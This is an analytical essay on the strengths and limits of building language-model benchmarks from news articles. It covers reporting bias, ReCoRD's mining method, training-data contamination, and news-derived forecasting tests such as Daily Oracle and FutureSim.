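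However, 85% of countries in the Global South and 53% of those in the Global North received about as much news attention as their landslides in EM-DAT would suggest. Most of the remaining northern countries received more.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a list of 188 natural disasters and 282 attacks from the first half of 2020 in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*. They searched about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French, using keywords to find candidates and a language model to check whether each article was about the event. Half of the events had 13 or fewer articles in English, and at least half had none in French.

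The number of deaths was one of the best predictors of coverage, but a country's wealth mattered too. According to a model of US news, a disaster in Nigeria must kill ten times as many people as one in Russia to get the same coverage, and a terrorist attack must kill 21 times as many. An older study of US television found that a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe. The newer data cover only six months, when the start of the pandemic dominated the news.

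The amount of news coverage an event receives can be far out of proportion to its death toll. The Taal volcano eruption in the Philippines, which killed one person according to the researchers' data, received 2,617 articles, while an earthquake in Turkey that killed 41 people received 1,100. The data probably understate how selective news is, because the database of attacks relies on media reports. An attack that no journalist reported would be missing from both the database and the articles.

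In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), which Madureira and colleagues cite, Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed that an event is more likely to become news if it is unexpected or negative, or if it involves powerful countries or well-known people. Timing also matters, because a daily newspaper is suited to events that begin and end within a day, such as a murder. Heart disease, however, kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so a headline about it would be the same each day, as Our World in Data points out.

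These comparisons do not include novels, encyclopedias or other kinds of text, so they can't show that news is more distorted than the alternatives. But they give no reason to think that switching to news makes a dataset more representative of the world.

### What an article leaves out

Journalists select again when they decide what to put in a story. *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) treats the choice of events and the omission of facts from a story as separate forms of media bias. If each event that gets covered has one article, the two combine as follows:

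mentions of a fact = events × share of events covered × share of articles that state the fact

Suppose there are 10,000 car crashes and newspapers cover 1% of them. Of the resulting 100 articles, 30 mention rain and none mention that the cars had wheels. If newspapers covered every crash in the same way, 3,000 articles would mention rain, but still none would mention wheels. A dataset builder can reduce bias in the selection of events by mining more outlets or choosing articles to match official statistics, but neither method adds facts that no journalist would write down.

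There is much less evidence on what articles omit than on which events get covered. Public records list deaths and earthquakes, but there is no list of everything an article could have included. Most of the research is about slanted reporting. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) defines the omission of relevant facts as leaving out what "a reasonable reader would need to interpret the main claim fairly". A reader doesn't need to be told about the wheels, so leaving them out is not bias by this definition.

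Methods for detecting omissions have the same limitation. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) compares an article with other outlets' stories about the same event, which can reveal what one outlet left out but not what all of them left out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to classify the omissions it found in a sample of 500 English and 500 Chinese articles. The types included missing background, comparisons and information about who was responsible. Readers might not know these things, but reporting bias also includes the omission of things that every reader knows.

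Researchers who use newspapers to study injuries have found more practical gaps. The articles studied in *Online Newspaper Reports on Ambulance Accidents in Austria, Germany, and Switzerland* did not include enough information to establish how fast each ambulance was going, where the injured people sat, or whether they wore seat belts. *Newspaper reporting of homicide-suicide and mental illness* suggests that reporters may have left out an offender's mental illness because it didn't interest them or they had no access to medical information.

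News can also be more detailed than official data. *Pediatric falls from windows and balconies* found that newspapers in the United Arab Emirates recorded the floor from which a child fell more precisely than the researchers' hospital registry. The floor is an obvious detail for such a story. These studies show that what an article includes depends on what is newsworthy and what the reporter can find out, but they do not measure how often articles omit commonplace facts.

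For commonplace facts, the word counts by Gordon and Van Durme are still better evidence. Gordon and Van Durme also note that a writer who says someone is a Canadian citizen will rarely add that the person was born in Canada, because readers will assume it. If the person was born elsewhere, the writer is likely to mention it, as in "an Egyptian-born Canadian". Readers who already know what is normal can therefore learn something from what an article doesn't mention.

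### The best case for mining

The best argument for mining starts from the fact that writers rely on knowledge they don't state. In 2002, Lenhart Schubert called this "a largely untapped source of general knowledge in texts", which Zhang and colleagues quote in *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*. A test could use this knowledge by giving a model two parts of a story and checking whether it can infer the connection the journalist left unstated.

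ReCoRD's design follows this idea. No query may share a sequence of three words with its passage, so the knowledge that connects them is often not stated in either. People asked to write test items might never think of that knowledge, but journalists writing for ordinary readers use it without noticing.

One example in ReCoRD supports this argument better than the dataset builders' explanation of it does. The passage describes photographs that Thomas Senf took while Stephan Siegrist climbed a frozen waterfall lit from below. In the query, "Mr X", with lights illuminating his efforts, seems to be on the set of a science fiction film. The reader needs to know that the man in the pictures is the climber and not the photographer, which no newspaper would bother to explain. Zhang and colleagues say that the reader needs to know that such scenes are typical of science fiction films, but the passage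 already compares the scene to one.

Another example is less convincing. A backpacker puts up a poster to find a man she saw on a beach in New Zealand, and William Scott Chalmers comes forward. In the query, Mr. Chalmers walks up to her with champagne and says "Hello, I'm X". The builders say this requires knowing that people introduce themselves when they first meet, but anyone who knows what "I'm" means can fill in the speaker's name without that knowledge.

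*Evaluating Machine Common Sense via Cloze Testing* (2022) also supports cloze queries, arguing that they can depend entirely on common sense if they meet certain criteria. One is that the context determines the answer. ReCoRD's climber item meets that criterion, but its ambiguous items don't.

Mined items can therefore test some knowledge that text leaves out. This is an advantage over counting direct statements, but it does not correct distorted frequencies. A model could answer the climber item correctly and still rate plane crashes as more common than motorcycle crashes.

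### Knowledge that no query needs

A query tests a piece of knowledge only if a reader without it would choose a different answer. Journalists assume in nearly every story that people breathe, but it is hard to think of a story in which the missing name depends on that fact. The same is true of many facts that Gordon and Van Durme say text never states, such as that nobody can grab something out of reach. A test mined from news may therefore have no items that require this knowledge, even though journalists rely on it all the time.

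Using names as answers narrows the range further. Commonplace facts are mostly about kinds of things, such as bananas and trees, so a test can ask about them most directly by removing a common noun, verb or adjective. ReCoRD's program removes only names, so it can't remove "yellow" even if an article describes a yellow banana.

Months before ReCoRD appeared, *Knowledgeable Reader* (2018) pointed out a similar limitation. It added facts from a database of common knowledge to a reading model and tested the model on the Children's Book Test. It argued that common sense would help less with CNN/Daily Mail and Who-did-What, because the answers in those datasets are mainly names. ReCoRD's creators tried to avoid this limitation by choosing queries that are further removed from the passage. They counted 75 of 100 sampled items as needing common sense, but the item with Mr. Chalmers suggests that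 this count is too high.

The choice of events also affects which knowledge a test covers. A collection with many crime stories and few about heart disease will contain more queries about arrests than about chest pain. ReCoRD's examples include a copyright lawsuit, a stolen Porsche, a tax dispute and a footballer's transfer. The builders picked these as illustrations, not as a representative sample, but each is the kind of event journalists tend to report. A test made from such stories can show whether a model understands what usually follows a theft, but not whether it knows how rare thefts are.

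The scores of later models are another reason for doubt. Models trained only on text passed the human score on ReCoRD within about a year. Whether they used common sense, shortcuts or both, they learned it from text, so ReCoRD can't contain many items that depend on knowledge text fails to convey.

### The journalist's answer and the likeliest answer

The name in the journalist's sentence is not always the most likely one, as the item about ambiverts showed. In another item, which the builders class as ambiguous, the reference answer may be the less likely choice. In the passage, the head of the Australian company Wesfarmers suggests that its rival Aldi may not be paying its fair share of tax. In the query, X's average tax rate was almost 31% of its profit. The reference answer is Aldi, but a reader who takes the accusation seriously has some reason to choose Wesfarmers, because a company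 that avoids tax would probably pay a lower rate.

News coverage can make such cases more common by favoring surprises. Suppose a champion football team plays 100 matches against amateurs and wins 95, and newspapers publish one article on each of the five defeats but on only 19 of the wins. A reader who always picks the champions would be right about 95% of the matches but only 79% of the 24 articles. The opening paragraphs of a real article would normally give the result, so this problem affects only details that the passage leaves open.

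ReCoRD's human filter also reduces the problem. If crowdworkers always chose the champions, they would fail to match the journalist on the five defeats, and the builders would discard those items. The correct answer to each of the remaining 19 would be the most likely one. But this improvement comes from the crowdworkers' judgments. The filter can only discard items, so it can't restore the 76 wins that no newspaper reported.

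Nobody checked the answers in the narrative cloze test, an earlier test made from existing text. In this test, a system receives some of the events in a story and ranks its guesses for a missing one. According to *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), a program that ranked events by how often they occur in text, and so always guessed "X said", was extremely hard to beat. Speaking is common in life, but it is especially common in text because writers quote people. Researchers were getting higher scores without showing that their systems knew more about how events unfold.

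*Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* (2020) tested this weakness with sets of 2,000 items in which the correct answer was a less frequent event. A language model's performance dropped sharply, while a system designed to learn causes held up better. The language model had apparently favored the events that text mentions most often.

In response, the 2016 dataset ROCStories used everyday stories written by crowdworkers instead of existing text. This was done to test common sense, but it risked elicitation bias. Two years later, ReCoRD returned to existing text to avoid that bias.

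Three of ReCoRD's authors had helped build JOCI, for which Zhang and colleagues rejected cloze queries as "not viable". They wanted systems to judge how likely something is in the real world, which they called "subtly but crucially distinct" from predicting other sentences in the same text. ReCoRD tests something close to that kind of prediction.

JOCI and ReCoRD have different aims, so this is not a flat contradiction. JOCI tests whether a model can judge how likely a statement is, while ReCoRD tests whether it can use what it knows to complete a statement that someone actually wrote. The JOCI paper also compares its method to LAMBADA, a cloze dataset whose builders kept only items that people could guess from the wider context. ReCoRD combines cloze queries with a similar human check.

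For reporting bias, the most important difference between JOCI and ReCoRD is the role of the crowdworkers. Gordon and Van Durme suggested combining mining with human ratings to estimate how often the mined facts hold in the world. JOCI does something like this by using people's ratings as its reference answers. ReCoRD does not include what crowdworkers thought was more likely when they disagreed with the journalist.

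### One claim and two biases

The ReCoRD paper claims that mining reduces elicitation bias and cites three works in support, two of them about reporting bias. It cites the same three when it says that ROCStories could suffer from elicitation bias because crowdworkers wrote its stories. The paper's analysis and experiments measure neither bias, so support for the claim about mining has to come from the cited works.

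The first paper, by Gordon and Van Durme, measures bias in text not written for a test. One of its sources was Gigaword, the news archive that JOCI's builders later used. The paper therefore gives a reason to be careful with news and no evidence that using news reduces bias.

The second study, by Misra and colleagues, is about reporting bias, though it is easier to mistake for a study of elicitation because some of its data are captions that crowdworkers wrote on request. The researchers cite Gordon and Van Durme for the problem they study, and they also used tags that Flickr users added to photographs without being asked. If people leave out the obvious in both captions and tags, the request can't be the main cause, and removing it won't solve the problem.

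Only *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* discusses elicitation bias as a separate problem, and it cites different studies for the two biases. Even this paper supports only part of ReCoRD's method, since ReCoRD adopts its idea of using a program to supply the sentences but not its use of people's ratings as answers.

The two biases are easy to confuse because both come from people and both leave a dataset short of ordinary facts. "Elicitation" could also be meant broadly, to cover any description a person produces, which would explain why the paper cites all three works together. But journalists' articles are also descriptions produced by people, so mining news would not avoid elicitation bias in that sense. If "elicitation" means only asking people to write items, mining news does remove some of its effects, but then two of the three citations are not about elicitation.

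Gordon and Van Durme found reporting bias in text that included news, though someone who relied on ReCoRD's citations might conclude that news avoids it.

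## What automatic mining costs and gains

Zhang and colleagues mined news partly to reduce bias and partly because they consider the method cost-efficient. They give no total cost, but their figures allow a rough estimate. In ReCoRD's human filter, crowdworkers answered about 266,000 queries. The researchers asked them to spend at least 30 seconds on each one and paid them an average of $3.60 an hour. The filter therefore cost at least $8,000, or six to seven cents for each of the 120,730 items in the final dataset.

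Vania and colleagues paid their crowdworkers about $15 an hour, roughly four times what ReCoRD paid. At that higher rate, ReCoRD's filter would have cost at least $33,000, or nearly 28 cents an item, and probably more, since few people can read a 170-token passage and choose a name in 30 seconds. Most of ReCoRD's apparent saving therefore comes from low pay. The comparison within Vania and colleagues' own study is fairer because hourly pay was the same for both tasks. There, labelling a pair that a program had found cost less than half as much as writing a hypothesis.

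Mining can also produce large datasets. A program extracted 1.4 million queries from CNN and the Daily Mail, but Chen and colleagues thought that people could not confidently answer about a quarter of the CNN items they checked. The size advantage shrinks once a builder removes such items and the easy ones. ReCoRD has almost exactly as many items as NewsQA, whose questions crowdworkers wrote, and about a fifth as many as SNLI.

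Mined items cover only what journalists report, and in ReCoRD every answer is a name. But the questions people choose to write can also be narrow. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked at websites where people post questions about the future and bet on the answers. Polymarket leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sports results, while Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day.

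Copyright is a growing obstacle to mining news. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) collected quiz questions from news websites and cited the fair-use provision of US copyright law. By 2025, many publishers had blocked programs that copy web pages. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Reuters and the Associated Press had blocked even Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, because companies were using such copies to train commercial models. A benchmark builder who relies on Common Crawl can mine only the outlets that still allow copying.

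| | Crowd writing | Mining news |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the same hourly pay | 40 cents to write a hypothesis | 17.5 cents to label a pair that a program found |
| Scale | 119,633 questions in NewsQA, 570,152 pairs in SNLI | 1.4 million unfiltered queries from CNN and the Daily Mail, 120,730 filtered ones in ReCoRD |
| Topics | What occurs to the writers | What journalists cover |
| Answers | Names, dates, numbers and clauses in NewsQA, with no answer for 9.5% of questions | Only names in ReCoRD |
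| Copyright | Affects borrowed passages, but not the new sentences | Affects both passage and query |
| Contamination | The written sentence is new when the dataset appears | The query and its answer are already in a published article |

### Contamination in ReCoRD

Contamination is the presence of test items, or of the text they came from, in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues collected 22,000 new articles for ReCoRD, which made it harder to cheat by looking up the missing names. But the articles were on the web, and within two years developers were training models on much of it.

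Those developers checked for overlap with a method from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They called a test item "dirty" if any sequence of about 13 words in it also occurred in the training data. They then compared the model's score on the remaining "clean" items with its score on the whole test. If the clean score is lower, the model may have memorized some answers.

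| Model | Size of training corpus | ReCoRD items with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens | 61% |
| FLAN (2021) | More than 2 trillion tokens | 68% |
| GLaM (2021) | More than 1.6 trillion tokens | 98.6% |

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gives the figures for GPT-3 and FLAN, and *GLaM* (2021) gives those for GLaM. Corpus size doesn't explain the differences, since GLaM's corpus was smaller than FLAN's. Some matches are also harmless, since a sequence of 13 words might be a quotation that dozens of outlets printed.

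Overlap with training data is a bigger problem for mined items than for written ones. FLAN's developers found that the query overlapped with the training data in 2,320 of 10,000 ReCoRD items. A model that has read the original sentence about "Stairway to Heaven" might fill in "Taurus" from memory. Adversarial NLI's first two rounds overlapped almost completely, but in 97% to 98% of cases the overlap was in the Wikipedia passage, not in the hypothesis that a crowdworker had written. In a version of SQuAD, both the question and the answer overlapped in only five of about 11,000 items. Having seen a passage gives a model some background, but not the answer to a question written later. Written items lose this protection once someone posts them online.

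It is unclear how much contamination raised ReCoRD scores. FLAN scored 4.6% on all the items and 4.5% on the clean ones. Its developers marked the result as suspect because this is a relative drop of 2.7%, but a gap of a tenth of a point could easily be chance. Both scores are also oddly low, since FLAN averaged 67.8% on ReCoRD across several wordings of the instructions. The contamination check used only one wording. GPT-3 scored 90.2% without any training on the task, close to the human score of 91.3%, but we can't tell how much of that score came from reading and how much from memory.

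### Questions newer than the model

Researchers now build tests from news mainly because a model can't have memorized an article published after its training ended. That reason has little to do with elicitation bias.

In RealTime QA, an early example, Kasai and colleagues posted about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday from June 2022, taken from the weekly quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Journalists had written these questions for their readers, so the researchers only had to extract them. By June 2023 there were 1,470 questions. GPT-3 answered 44.9% correctly without retrieved articles and 66.5% with recent articles from a search engine. The researchers, using Google, got 96.7% right on a sample of 300.

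Some questions could be answered without recent news. When Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, for example, one quiz included a question about the year the browser first appeared. Kasai and colleagues estimate that 10% to 12% of the questions are like this, too few for memory to explain GPT-3's score. If GPT-3 had answered all of these correctly and guessed among four options on the rest, it would have scored about 34%. The other 11 points probably came from general knowledge that made some options unlikely, or from clues in the options.

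These questions also become less useful as models learn the news they cover. *NeoQA* (2025) tested models on 2,208 questions from RealTime QA and its sources, dated from June 2022 to September 2024, without giving them any articles. Scores were steadily lower for more recent questions, probably because the models had learned the older news in training, although the questions may also have changed. The paper's own benchmark avoids this problem by using invented news events, but it therefore doesn't test models on text that journalists wrote.

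Even the date when a model's training ended is uncertain. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the date for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told that model that its knowledge ran to November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. This may have been a good guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The researchers suggest allowing a margin of a few months, or using only events after the model's release. Both remedies leave fewer usable questions, and the gap between the end of training and release has been shrinking.

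### From an article to a dated question

Most of the newer tests measure how well models predict events. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, introduced Daily Oracle, which adds new questions every day. Their study uses 31,510 questions from news published between 2020 and 2024. Each day, a model summarizes six articles. For each article, it writes two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions, and invents three wrong options for each multiple-choice question. A model then gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, such as whether the answer is correct and whether anyone could have known it before the article appeared. Daily Oracle keeps questions that score at least 13 of the 14 points.

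Four people applied the same criteria to 60 of the questions. The model's decision to keep or reject a question matched their combined judgment 85% of the time. But the four agreed with each other only a little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.26, so their judgment is an uncertain standard for measuring the model.

Over the period, the tested models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice ones. When Dai and colleagues supplied the source article, accuracy rose to around 90%, so most of the questions can be answered from it.

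Chandak and colleagues drop the options altogether and ask for a short answer. One of their questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. It comes from a live blog that the Guardian published that day, and the reference answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers take articles from Common Crawl's monthly news archive. A search engine is less safe, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo in pages from before October 2024, and found one dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize it won in October.
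2. A model, DeepSeek-v3, writes up to three questions per article. Each comes with some background, a rule for deciding the answer, and an answer of usually one to three words copied from the article.
3. The model proposes a date by which the answer was known. If the article appeared earlier than that, the program uses the publication date.
4. A different model, Llama 4 Maverick, checks that the article supports the answer, that the question looks forward, and that only one answer is possible. If several questions pass, it keeps the best.
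5. The same model looks for hints and rewrites them. A program then discards any question that still contains the answer.
6. The researchers remove questions with numerical answers and those about events before 2024.

| Stage | Questions left | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written from 248,321 articles | 744,963 | 100% |
| After the validity check | 295,274 | 40% |
| After choosing one question per article | 157,260 | 21% |
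| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 | 20% |
| After removing numerical answers | 62,279 | 8% |
| After removing events before 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

Step 5 is necessary because more than 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer, even though the instructions forbade it. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Step 6 removes numerical answers, so most of the remaining answers are names of people or places, a restriction also found in ReCoRD.

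As a check on the finished set, another model read each source article and gave the reference answer 95% of the time. The researchers intended these questions for training and were stricter with their test set. They started with 1,000 questions written by a stronger model, removed those that a model with web search could not answer, corrected the dates, and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 302. The stronger model was about ten times as expensive as DeepSeek-v3.

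Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, refined this procedure and produced 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles about events between January and March 2026. The models relive those months one day at a time. They can search news published up to the simulated date and revise their predictions whenever they like. For each question, a model can give several possible answers with probabilities, and its score is:

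score = 1 − sum over answers of (probability given − 1 if the answer is true, or − 0 if it is false)²

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the true answer and 0.3 to a false one, its score is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09), or 0.75. A model that makes no prediction scores 0, and one that gives a probability of 1 to a false answer scores −1.

The best model, GPT-5.5, ranked the true answer first on 25% of the questions. Several others had average scores below 0, so they would have scored higher by not answering. Goel and colleagues had removed easy questions, so the 25% does not mean that GPT-5.5 can predict a quarter of news events. Like RealTime QA, the test will also become less useful over time, because newer models can learn what happened in early 2026 from their training data.

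### Questions that know the outcome

A question written after an event can reveal part of the answer without naming it. The question about Ukraine's prime minister shows that parliament will confirm somebody by July 17. Someone writing the question a week earlier would have had to allow for a delayed or failed vote.

Paleka and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which nothing is wrong with the question itself. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A model can deduce that the answer is "no" from the date of the test and the fact that the question already has an answer, without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that events had settled at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set before the deadline, so no forecast was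 needed.

Other questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One Daily Oracle question is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have said this was almost impossible, but the answer is yes, and a model that recognizes a question made from a news story would answer correctly. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are this specific, though they admit the judgment is subjective.

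Reporting bias makes this worse, because newspapers rarely write about events that don't happen. They report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but usually not that schools in Washington are staying open. Suppose 1,000 school districts each have a 1% chance of closing, and ten of them close. Newspapers publish one article on each of those ten, and one on each of five districts that stay open. A program turns the 15 articles into questions about whether the schools will close. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better.

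| Forecast for every district | Score on the 15 questions from news | Score on all 1,000 districts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of closing | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 67% chance of closing | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The test made from news would rank the forecaster who is nearly always wrong above the one who is right about the risk. Adding questions with the answer "no" evens out the number of yes and no answers, but the test still leaves out the districts that no newspaper mentioned.

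Companies that close down have the same effect. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what a company would earn in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early that year, the correct answer is $0. But few journalists write about a company that no longer exists, so a program that writes questions from articles is unlikely to produce this one.

Writing the questions before the events solves much of this. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had models research topics on the web and write 1,499 questions, then found out the answers several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were clear and possible to check, and that the system answered about 95% correctly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 9% of the questions are either faulty or wrongly answered. The method's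 main drawback is the wait for answers, during which newer models may replace the ones being tested.

### A model as the writer

As in SNLI, the writer of a Daily Oracle question starts from the answer and looks for words to fit. The model has to write a question with the answer "yes" and then one with the answer "no". One of the "no" questions is whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". Hardly anyone would phrase it that way without knowing that the witness was Cohen.

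To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained a small DeBERTa model from 2021 on Daily Oracle's earlier questions and tested it on later ones. The model was given no articles and had learned nothing about the events during its original training. It scored up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general model that Dai and colleagues tested, averaged 61.8% on the multiple-choice questions for 2024. The small model may have learned some useful facts from the earlier questions, but it is unlikely to have been the better forecaster.

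The researchers then rebuilt the questions with a newer model and better instructions, and the small model's score fell to 55%, still more than twice the score expected from guessing. On yes-or-no questions that people wrote for Metaculus and Manifold, it scored 55% and 59%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Better models and instructions evidently reduce the clues, but there were fewer clues in the questions people wrote before the events.

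A further problem arises when the model that writes the questions is also tested on them. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day from the articles of each of six regional BBC services and was also one of the models tested. The researchers had compared several models and found that it wrote the most rigorous questions. They varied the position of the correct option and gave every model identical questions, which they hoped would offset most of any advantage it had. But identical questions don't remove the advantage if their wording suits one model better than the others.

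### News that a model helped to write

When Zhang and colleagues mined news in 2018, they could assume that a person had written it. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, found signs that this is changing. He gave a small version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each of 34 languages, had it write the second halves, and compared its vocabulary with that of the original endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the originals.

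For each language, Juzek picked the 20 words that the model overused most and counted them in real news. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1% between 2020–2021, before ChatGPT was released, and 2023–2024, afterwards. It rose in 26 of the languages and fell in eight. Comparison words, which the model and the journalists used equally often, became 4.5% less frequent.

These figures measure the use of words, not the share of articles that a model wrote. Some journalists may have had a model draft or polish their text, and others may have picked up the vocabulary from reading. Changes in the news itself could also affect the counts, though they are unlikely to increase the use of words typical of a model in so many languages at once.

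When a model wrote some of the mined news, the effect on a test depends on the reference answer. If a program removes a word from a model-written sentence, the reference answer is the word that model chose, so similar models have an advantage in restoring it. A question about who became prime minister is safer because the answer doesn't depend on who wrote the article. But a model may still have influenced which details the article included, and the program can only ask about those.
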